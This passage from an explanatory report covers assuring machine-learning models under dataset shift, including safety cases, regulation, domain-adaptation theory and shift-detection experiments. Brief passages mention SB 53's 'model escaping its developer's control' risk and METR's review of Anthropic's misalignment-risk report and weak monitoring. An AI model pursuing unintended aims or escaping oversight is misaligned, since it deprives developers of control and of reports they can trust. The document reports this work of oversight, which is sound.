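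AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts this approach to components that learn from data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages:

1. **Scope:** describe the whole system, the environment in which it will operate and the harm it could cause.
2. **Requirements:** translate the safety needs of the system into requirements for the model.
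3. **Data:** decide what data those requirements call for, collect them and check them.
4. **Learning:** train the model and justify the choices made.
5. **Verification:** test the model on data that the developers did not have.
6. **Deployment:** install the model in the wider system, test it there and watch whether the assumptions still hold.

In the data stage, developers write requirements under four headings. Data are relevant if they match the intended environment, complete if they cover the range of situations in it, balanced if no important situation is too rare in the sample, and accurate if measurements and labels are right. Developers have to justify these requirements, log how they obtained the data, and record the results of checking the data. The fracture dataset labelled by a plaster-room clerk should fail on accuracy, and five years of loans to salaried customers should fail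 on relevance for a website open to everyone.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried the approach on the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The system learned from past records by reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the actions that lead to the highest reward. Here the reward was based on whether patients survived.

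The team drew on doctors' opinions and published research to define four hazards, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low. They turned these into unsafe scenarios they could count in the records. In three of the four, the AI Clinician's recommendations were hazardous less often than the human clinicians' decisions. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance. The team then changed the reward to penalise hazardous choices and retrained the system, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance.

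This is good evidence that developers can use a safety argument to improve a model, because the hazards led directly to a change in training. The comparison with doctors is weaker, because a doctor may have withheld a drug for a reason that is not in the data, such as the patient's choice to end treatment. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that missing context may explain some apparently hazardous decisions, and they selected the data to limit this problem.

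The data also limit where the argument applies. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Anyone arguing for using the AI Clinician in London in 2022 would have to explain why those patients, drugs and care practices were relevant there. Counting hazards in the Boston records can't show this, because hazards may be equally rare in those records whether or not the London patients are similar. AMLAS provides a place to state this problem, but solving it would still require local evidence.

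An assurance case can also fail because the people who write it set out to confirm what they already believe. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A hospital could make the same mistake with a model that has run for years without complaints, especially if nobody records the patients it misses.

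### Laws on frontier AI

Two US states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law has much effect on ordinary decision systems.

The first reason is the kind of model they cover. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and only those with over $500 million in annual revenue must meet its framework requirement. Epic's sepsis model and Zillow's pricing algorithm are many orders of magnitude smaller. The second reason is the kind of harm they cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something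 like help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A sepsis alert that missed hundreds of patients, one at a time and in different hospitals, would not meet this definition.

When a hospital tool runs on a frontier model, the tool's designers can read the information that the developer must publish about a new model, including its intended uses. But the developer's framework is about catastrophic harm, so a hospital should not treat it as evidence that the model gives safe advice on prescriptions.

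Frontier developers and hospitals face a similar question about whether their evidence supports their conclusions. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

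If a low estimate of risk depends on a model's limited ability, it may no longer hold when a more capable model replaces the one in the report, even if the training methods and safeguards stay the same. The safety argument would then have failed to transfer to the new model. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Hospitals that judge a product from its published summary cannot correct their judgement in this way.

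### The texts compared

In the table, "disclosure" means a company must state the facts but does not have to meet any standard. For voluntary texts, the entries describe recommendations.

| Text | Force in early December 2026 | Origin of data recorded? | Data compared with setting? | Tested where used? | Action when conditions change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | **Binding**, but not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, as far as the purpose requires | Not at each site | Yes |
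| HTI-1, hospital prediction tools | **Binding** until December 28, 2026 | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure of any results | Disclosure of plans |
| Regulation B, credit scores that use age | **Binding** | In part | In part | Yes, once the lender has enough loans | Yes |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Voluntary draft | Yes | Yes | Not at each site | For some devices |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Voluntary, but an authorised plan is **binding** | For new data | For new data | Only if planned | Only for planned changes to the device |
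| Bank guidance of 2011 | Withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank guidance of 2026 | Voluntary | In part | In general terms | Yes, by comparing outputs with outcomes | Yes |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AMLAS | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes, after installation | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | **Binding** on large frontier developers, in New York from January 2027 | No | No | No | Only for catastrophic risks |

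Most of the clear answers come from voluntary texts. Regulation B is the only binding text that requires an organisation to test a model on its own customers, and only if the model scores their age. No row in the table covers retailers or property companies unless they do something else listed there, such as recognising faces. They must still obey consumer-protection law, but the FTC issued its orders against Rite Aid and Workado after the systems had been in use, and those orders bind only the two companies.

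### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules first point to cost. The US health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, although this total includes savings from many criteria unrelated to AI. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final text of that rule, argues that lower barriers to entry will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Paperwork does cost smaller companies more per customer. If documenting a tool costs $200,000, a company with 1,000 hospital customers needs to recover $200 from each, while a company with ten needs to recover $20,000 from each.

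Delay can also harm patients. Epic's second sepsis model did better than its first at every site in a four-system study, so a rule that delayed the second by a year would have kept a worse model in use. Planned-change agreements with the FDA address this problem sensibly, because they remove repeat applications but keep the test. The EU's reason for delaying its requirements is also fair. A company that must comply before the technical standards exist has to guess what "sufficiently representative" data are, and a wrong guess can do more harm to a small company.

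The argument that nobody reads the documents is weaker, because the committee that chooses a hospital's software has a use for details of the training set, as some commenters on the rule pointed out. Reed Smith notes that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, and clinicians on a ward may indeed have little use for those details. The California Attorney General (2026), writing about the proposal, compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Such a label is likewise useful to the person buying the food, even if few people read it at the table.

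Those who want stricter rules also point out that the developer already knows which hospitals supplied the data, in which years, and how it defined the outcome. It can write this down once for buyers, who don't have this information. Without a common rule, each hospital has to ask for it in its own contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to do this and to ask again at every update. A large hospital group may well get an answer, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably nobody whose job is to ask. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) described the attributes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records, so their removal leaves no earlier federal version to fall back on.

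The two sides may not need to disagree as much in practice as they do on principle, because some requirements cost much more to meet than others. Listing the source hospitals, the dates and the definition of the label takes a developer little extra work if it kept proper records, and buyers should know if it didn't keep them. Testing a model in every hospital is expensive and needs outcomes that the developer doesn't have. A light rule could require developers to provide the list and leave the testing to users, as Regulation B leaves it to lenders.

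Medicare's WISeR pilot is an example of what a regulator can learn by checking. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and they receive part of the savings from denials. Records released after a lawsuit showed that in the first three months officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in those 22 cases, since a cautious system may be meant to pass doubtful requests to a person. But because officials recorded both decisions, outsiders could at least see how much depended on the human review.

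## What can be known before outcomes are observed

A lender that makes five-year car loans may wait years to learn which borrowers repay, and a hospital may wait days or weeks to learn which patients had sepsis. Until then, they have only the inputs for each new case and the model's outputs. These are sometimes enough to work out how often the model is wrong, but researchers have proved that some failures cannot be detected from this data.

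*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) formally describes the situation in which a developer has cases with known outcomes from an old site and cases without outcomes from a new one. Let p(x) be the share of old cases with inputs x, and q(x) the share of new cases with those inputs. What the developer can infer from the two sets of cases depends on the type of dataset shift.

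### Covariate shift and reweighting

Under a covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the model is wrong equally often at both sites for any given kind of patient. Only the mix of patients differs. If e(x) is the error rate for patients with inputs x, the error rate at the new site is the sum of q(x) × e(x) over all kinds of patient. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives:

new error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) × w(x) × e(x), where w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

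The right-hand side is an average over cases from the old site, where the outcomes are known. To compute it, the developer weights each error in those cases by w(x). The same formula works for any other loss, such as the money lost on a bad loan.

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients. At the original hospital, 20% of patients are older, so the overall error rate is 8%. At the new hospital, 70% are older, so the developer gives each older patient in the original data a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 and each younger patient a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Among 1,000 patients at the original hospital, the model made 40 errors on the 800 younger patients and 40 on the 200 older ones. The weighted count is 40 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5 = 155 errors per 1,000 patients, so the developer can predict an error rate of 15.5% at the new hospital before observing any outcomes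 there.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few patients. By a standard approximation, these 1,000 weighted patients give about as much information as 390 unweighted ones. With dozens of inputs, few patients have identical records, so developers can't estimate p(x) and q(x) simply by counting matching records. Instead, they often train a second model to predict which site a record came from. If this model is trained on equal numbers of old and new records and gives a record a probability s of being new, the record's weight is s ÷ (1 − s). A record with an 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 4. Azizmalayeri and colleagues warn that the usual linear version of this second model can miss complicated differences between patients.

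#### Patients missing from the old data

The formula fails for any kind of patient absent from the old data, because p(x) is then zero and the weight is calculated by dividing by p(x). Suppose that 10% of the new hospital's patients are over 90 and the old data include nobody that age. If reweighting gives an error rate of 14% for everyone else, the overall rate could be anywhere from 12.6%, if the model is never wrong about patients over 90, to 22.6%, if it is always wrong about them. Adding more old data would not narrow that range if those data also included nobody over 90.

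Having very few such patients is nearly as bad. If two of the 1,000 patients in the old data were over 90, each would have a weight of 50, and an error on either one would add five percentage points to the estimate.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a measure of this problem called the weight ratio, the smallest value of p ÷ q for any group. It is zero if a group is missing from the old data. In the example with two age groups, it is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. Under a covariate shift, the new error rate cannot exceed the old one divided by this ratio, so the limit here is 28%. This limit is much higher than the true rate of 15.5%, but a buyer can calculate it even if the vendor publishes only an overall error rate and the ages of its patients.

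### Estimating a new prevalence from the alert rate

Under a prevalence shift, the share of patients with the condition changes, but sick patients look like earlier sick patients and healthy ones like earlier healthy ones. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) therefore stay the same. Every alert is either a correct alert about a sick patient or a false alarm about a healthy one, so:

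alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If sensitivity is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, an alert rate of 17% implies a prevalence of (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 10%. Of every 1,000 patients, 170 set off an alert and 80 of those have the condition, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 47%. A hospital could calculate this in its first week, without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

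After 1,000 patients, the estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points if the hospital knew the sensitivity and false-alarm rate exactly. The formula divides by the gap between those two rates, so the margin is much wider for a weak model. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the margin would be about 25 points.

The formula is also unreliable if healthy patients at the new hospital are harder to tell from sick ones. If the false-alarm rate has risen unnoticed to 15%, an alert rate of 17% means only about 3% of patients have the condition. A hospital that relied on the old false-alarm rate would overestimate the prevalence threefold.

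Hospitals can partly check whether only prevalence has changed by repeating the prevalence calculation at a second threshold. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2% at a higher threshold. If the first estimate of 10% prevalence is right, 6.8% of patients should score above that threshold. If 12% do, the formula gives a prevalence of 21%, which contradicts the first estimate, so something other than prevalence must have changed. Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence that only prevalence changed, because healthy patients whose records look like those of sick patients would raise both alert rates exactly as real cases do.

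Some developers try to avoid shifts by training a model on features that have the same distribution at both sites. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues) discusses the limits of this approach when prevalence differs. A model's error rate can't be smaller than the gap between its alert rate and the prevalence. If the matching gives the model the same alert rate at two hospitals with prevalences of 20% and 2%, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 18 percentage points.

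#### When the type of shift is unclear

Reweighting and the prevalence formula can give different answers from the same data. Suppose prevalence was 10% at the old hospital, where 47% of patients with an alert and 2.4% of those without one were sick. The alert rate is 24% at the new hospital, compared with 17% at the old one, and nothing else is known about the new hospital's patients.

If this is a covariate shift, patients with an alert are as likely to be sick as before, but there are more of them. The prevalence is then 0.24 × 47% + 0.76 × 2.4%, or about 13%. If it is a prevalence shift, the formula gives (24 − 10) ÷ 70 = 20%. No calculation on the alerts can determine which is right, but knowing why the alert rate rose would help. An outbreak of the disease points to a prevalence shift, while a new ward for frail patients, whose age and frailty raise their risk, points to a covariate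 shift.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Concept shifts are even harder to detect, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. A short proof shows that no test of the inputs can detect such a change.

Suppose a lender has just opened a website and approved its first applicants. In world A, 5% of them will default, the same rate as in its branches. In world B, 20% will, because many are self-employed with unstable incomes, which the application form does not record. The distribution of answers on the forms, P(X), is the same in both worlds, but the probability of default given those answers, P(Y|X), differs.

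1. Take any test that uses only the forms and the model's outputs. Let a be the chance that it raises an alarm in world A.
2. Because P(X) is the same, any particular set of forms is equally likely to arrive in either world.
3. The model calculates its outputs from the forms, so the outputs have the same distribution too.
4. The chance of an alarm in world B is therefore also a.

If the lender sets the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, the test has a 5% chance of detecting the extra defaults in world B, the same as an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time. A million more forms would not help, and neither would the model's stated confidence, since that also comes from the forms. But the lender could soon tell the two worlds apart by observing outcomes. Among the first 100 loans to be repaid or default, it could expect about five defaults in world A and 20 in world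 B.

Concept shifts often coincide with changes in the inputs, which a test may detect. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, changed both which patients came to hospital and what a fever indicated. But an alarm about the inputs is evidence only that the patients have changed, and the model may be as accurate as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of accuracy. It notes that tests for covariate shift assume an unchanged P(Y|X), which hospitals typically can't verify, and that tests of accuracy need outcomes that may be late, expensive or unavailable.

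Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes rule out one of the worlds, in which case the proof no longer applies. The FTC could prove that some of Rite Aid's alerts were false without identifying anyone, because one person cannot be in New York and Los Angeles at the same time. Similarly, nobody scanned before the pandemic had COVID-19. Such facts settle some of the outcomes in advance, but they are available for few models.

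### Limits on every method of adaptation

A cleverer way of combining old outcomes with new inputs may not solve this problem. Ben-David and colleagues first show that reweighting can go badly wrong when a developer uses it to retrain a model. A blood marker that runs from 0 to 100 can serve as the input in their example.

At the old hospital, patients' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients between 70 and 90 are healthy, and all the others are sick. The new hospital has only patients between 90 and 100. The model has to use a single cut-off, classifying everyone below it as sick and everyone above it as healthy. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 70, which is wrong only for the top tenth of the old hospital's patients, so the model classifies everyone at the new hospital as healthy. Reweighting counts only the old hospital's patients between 90 and 100. They were all sick, so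 the cut-off moves to 100 and the model classifies everyone at the new hospital as sick.

The developer has the same data whether the new patients are sick or healthy. If they are sick, reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to zero. But if they are healthy, perhaps because the new hospital's laboratory measures the marker differently, reweighting raises it from zero to 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues then prove limits that apply to every possible method. They consider three assumptions that a developer might make:

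- P(Y|X) is the same at both sites (a covariate shift).
- The inputs have similar distributions at the two sites.
- Some single rule, of the kind the model can learn, is accurate at both.

Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough for success. The 2010 paper proves that neither is enough when combined only with the first. The proof again uses two worlds, and each new patient has opposite outcomes in the two worlds. Any prediction that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so a model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of those rates must be 50% or higher.

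Covariate shift, the assumption that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, helps little when their patients do not share input values. Suppose the marker takes only odd values at the old hospital and only even values at the new one. The distributions are very similar, because any range of values contains about the same share of patients at each. But no value occurs at both, so the old data do not restrict P(Y|X) at the new hospital, even under this assumption. Detailed medical records present a similar problem, since two patients seldom match on every input. Developers therefore also need to assume that similar patients have similar risks, which is often reasonable but can fail if an important factor is missing from the record.

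In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed to adapt a model can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that adaptation usually fails. They also describe settings where most of the cases can be unlabelled ones from the new site, which are much easier to collect. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that researchers have read too much into such hardness results. It claims that one widely cited proof relies on a problem from which we can learn nothing about tasks that would be easy to learn without a shift.

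The theory also gives an upper limit on the new error rate:

new error ≤ old error + d + λ

Here d measures the distance between the two distributions of inputs, and λ is the lowest error, summed over both sites, that any single rule of the allowed kind could achieve. If the old error is 5%, d is 3% and λ is 2%, the new error is at most 10%. A developer can estimate d from inputs alone, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some outcomes from the new site. Evidence that two hospitals have similar patients is therefore not enough to establish a limit on the error rate at the new one.

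### Learning to recognise unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has the more modest aim of identifying individual cases that differ from the development data, so that a person can handle them. The developer has plenty of familiar cases but does not know in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper on when unfamiliar data can be detected. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, they prove that no method works for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. One reason is that if some unfamiliar patients have the same inputs as some familiar ones, a detector has to make mistakes about one group or the other. Which mistake matters more depends on how common unfamiliar patients are, which can't be learned from the development data.

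Detecting unfamiliar cases can be impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. A finite sample always has gaps, and a new patient who falls into one may come from an unfamiliar group or may be an ordinary patient of a kind the developer did not sample. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this problem remains even if the developer can collect as many familiar cases as each situation requires.

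They also prove a more encouraging result for when a known minimum distance separates the two groups. Suppose a model's developers know that unfamiliar patients will always differ in age by more than five years from any patient the model was meant for. The detector can then accept anyone within five years of a patient in the development data and reject everyone else. It will never accept an unfamiliar patient, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the data grow. If the familiar patients' ages also lie within a known range, the developers can calculate in advance how many patients the data must include.

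This helps to explain why detectors can do well on test collections in which the unfamiliar images are obviously different. A chest X-ray model can probably learn to reject photographs of cats, but a hospital is more likely to worry about X-rays from a slightly different scanner. There may be no known minimum distance between those X-rays and the training images. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

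Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs cannot be used to determine whether the model is right. A model can be accurate for unusual patients and wrong about typical ones, for example after a concept shift.

### Diagrams of where two settings differ

All these methods depend on assumptions about what differs between two sites. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) show how to write such assumptions down and work out what follows from them. They observe that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper may warn that its results might not apply elsewhere without stating the conditions under which they would.

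Their method concerns the effects of actions, such as a treatment or an alert, rather than the accuracy of predictions. Analysts first draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They then add a square labelled S, with an arrow to every variable whose causes may work differently or be distributed differently in the two places. If they leave a variable unmarked, they are claiming that the process behind it is the same in both.

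Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. The only S points to age, Z. The effect of treatment X on outcome Y in New York is then:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all ages z

The asterisk stands for New York, and do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in a trial, instead of observing who gets it. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in people under 65 and by two in older people. If older people make up 20% of the population in Los Angeles and 70% in New York, the average benefit is 8.4 points in Los Angeles and 4.4 points in New York.

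The arithmetic is the same as in reweighting, but the diagram shows when it is justified. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* explains the rules in plainer terms. If the diagram has no S marks, the result applies unchanged. If it has S marks, researchers can carry the result over by averaging over Z, provided that holding Z fixed blocks every route from S to the outcome. If S points directly at the outcome, averaging over other variables will not help, and the researchers need outcomes from the new place.

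#### The same data with a different history

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the data record language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency correlates with age but has no effect on treatment or recovery, and it differs between the cities. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, the benefit of treatment will differ too. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language earlier, the benefit is the same in both cities, and averaging over proficiency would introduce an error. The recorded data could be identical in both cases.

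The same problem can arise when staff order a lactate test for 20% of patients at one hospital and 50% at another. The second hospital may have sicker patients, or it may have told nurses to order the test for everyone with a fever. If its patients are sicker, a trial result from the first hospital probably needs adjusting for severity. If the difference comes from the ordering rule, adjusting for it could make the result worse. A dated copy of the ordering protocol would help show which explanation is right, and without it even a million more patient records might not be enough to tell.

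An S mark records a belief about how the data arose, so placing one requires knowledge of the data's history. Provenance records therefore matter for transfer failures as well as for mislabelled data. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, bases its diagram on trial protocols, earlier literature, data and the researchers' own expertise. The protocols stated who could join each trial, and the researchers with experience in addiction medicine checked that the diagram was complete.

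Provenance can also show whether a difference between populations is real or was created by how the data were collected. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* represents a real difference by an arrow from S to a variable, and a difference created by data collection by an arrow from the variable to S. If a lender's data exclude the applicants it refused, the arrow should run from the applicants' characteristics to S, because those characteristics determined who entered the data.

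#### Using an early result in place of the final one

The diagrams can sometimes shorten the wait for outcomes. In MetroHealth's trial, sepsis alerts led to faster antibiotics and more days alive and out of hospital. Suppose another hospital differs only in how much an alert speeds up antibiotics, perhaps because it does not send alerts to pharmacists. It could estimate the benefit without waiting for its own patients' outcomes. It would measure treatment times with its own alerts for a few weeks, then average MetroHealth's results for each treatment time, weighted by how common that time was among its own patients.

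However, this works only if nothing unrecorded affects both treatment time and the outcome. Severity probably affects both, since very sick patients tend to get antibiotics quickly and are more likely to die. The hospital would need a good record of severity, and even then the estimate would depend on the diagram being right. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. If analysts know so little that they have to mark every variable as possibly different, they can't transfer anything from the old site.

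### What each kind of failure requires

| Failure | What inputs and outputs can reveal | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients far from any in the development data | That they have arrived | Outcomes, to measure accuracy for them |
| A new mix of familiar patients | The new error rate, if P(Y\|X) is unchanged | Provenance, to judge whether that is likely |
| A change in prevalence | The new prevalence, if sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are unchanged | Provenance, to judge whether that is likely |
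| A concept shift with unchanged inputs | Nothing | Outcomes |
| Sellers who accept only generous offers | Little, if their houses look the same in the database | Outcomes, including for houses the company did not buy |
| A label that measures the wrong quantity | Usually nothing | Provenance, or a direct measurement of the right quantity |

The arrival of clearly unfamiliar cases, in the first row, is the only failure a hospital can detect without outcomes or provenance, but it learns only that it should be careful. For the next two failures, software can calculate a precise number from inputs alone, but that number is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

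Provenance can also give early warning of a concept shift, although it can't measure how much damage the shift does. A hospital that records when it adopted a new drug knows when to start checking its mortality model, and a lender that records which channel each application came through knows which loans to follow first. The outcomes can then show whether the concern was justified.

When the label is wrong, collecting more outcomes of the same kind does not help. Another 10,000 fracture labels from the plaster-room log would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong accuracy figure. The clinic needs radiologists' readings for at least some patients, and it is unlikely to seek them unless the records show what the existing column contains.

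## Experiments on methods that detect unfamiliar data

Label-free detection means looking for a dataset shift or a loss of accuracy without knowing the true outcomes. The proofs show that it has limits, but only experiments can show how well detectors work within those limits. A detector can raise an alarm about a harmless shift or miss a loss of accuracy. It is easy to avoid one of these errors by ignoring the other, since a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Results also depend on whether a shift was natural, such as a new scanner, or artificial, such as noise that researchers added to images.

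### Comparing a new batch with an old one

The simplest detectors test whether a batch of new cases could have come from the same distribution as a batch of old ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of this two-sample test. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of new cases and a batch of old ones that the developers did not use for training.
2. Reduce each case to a few numbers, because tests work poorly on thousands of pixels at once. One way is to run the model and keep its output probabilities.
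3. For each of these numbers, find the largest gap between the batches in the share of cases at or below any value. If 60% of old cases and 45% of new ones score below 0.2, the gap there is 15 points.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. This is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the chosen level divided by the number of comparisons. With ten outputs and a level of 5%, it has to be below 0.5%.

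Rabanser and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, which they had artificially rotated, blurred with noise or otherwise altered. Testing the model's outputs worked best overall. With 1,000 new images it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for a test on the raw pixels. Detection depended heavily on the size of the shift and of the batch:

| Size of shift | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
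|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The small shifts included a change in prevalence, which the researchers made by removing some images of one class. The test detected this change 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% of the time with 1,000.

The test also flagged harmless differences. It flagged photographs of objects from new angles, although a classifier stayed accurate on them. It even flagged the standard test set of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes slanted slightly differently from those in the training set.

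This follows from what a p-value measures. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 52%. With 200 patients in each batch, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 in each, it is four times its standard error, so the test will almost certainly raise an alarm, even though the change is no more important. A large hospital will therefore get alarms about trivial shifts, while a small one will miss serious ones.

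Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a detected shift in the data is harmful. A second model picks out the new cases that look least like the old ones, and an expert labels them with the correct answers. If the original model does badly on these cases, the shift may be harmful. This method needs far fewer labels than a full test, but it probably exaggerates the harm, because the most unusual cases are often the hardest.

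Comparing outputs can also reveal a change in the model itself. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a study in which GPT-4 answered 25.5% of radiology exam questions differently when researchers repeated them several months later. The questions were identical, so a test of the inputs would have found no change. Some answers may have changed by chance, but a hospital that reruns a fixed set of cases can at least see that the answers differ.

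#### Software for describing a shift

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) presents DomainSAT, free software that can run these comparisons. Users can upload two tables of data and choose among standard tests without writing code.

The dashi library by Fernández-Narro and colleagues is more useful for working out when or where data changed. It calculates a distance between the data from every pair of months or hospitals, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and plots each month or hospital as a point, with similar ones close together. A sudden jump between two months might lead someone to ask whether the laboratory changed its equipment. If the outcomes are known, dashi can also train a model on the data from each month or hospital and test it on the others to show whether a shift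 affects accuracy.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

Natural shifts are a harder test than artificial ones such as rotated digits. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector compared the images and the outputs of a model that identifies 14 findings. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUROC across the 14 findings barely changed.

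Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor data as well as accuracy, since accuracy alone would have missed an obvious change in the patients. Someone who cares only about accuracy could count an alarm about that change as false, but it is still a reasonable prompt to retest the model even if the average score looks fine, because an average can hide a problem with one finding. When the team artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

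The team also simulated changes in the mix of patients, with 4,000 images in each batch. The detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in patients over 65 or in inpatients only when they reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference, so a hospital could not easily predict which changes its own detector would miss. With 500 images in each batch, the detector missed even the largest simulated increase in male patients. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small provider may need months, and by then its mix of patients may have changed again.

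### Hospital records in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, from 91 inputs such as laboratory results. They chose a detector by trying several on artificial shifts. The winner used the model's outputs and checked whether cases in the same batch were more alike than cases in different batches. They then applied it to differences that had occurred naturally:

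| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients' sex | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly at younger ages |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| From community hospitals to academic ones | Yes |
| From academic hospitals to community ones | No |
| A more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage | No |
| A change in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests | Yes |
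| COVID-19, over the whole period | No |
| COVID-19, in two-week windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The COVID-19 results show that the choice of period can hide a shift. A comparison that pooled the pandemic months detected no shift, because the first wave disrupted only part of the data. Shorter windows detected it, but they contain fewer patients and require more tests. A hospital that tests every day at the 5% significance level can expect false alarms on about 18 days a year if nothing changes. Those days would tend to cluster if the windows overlap.

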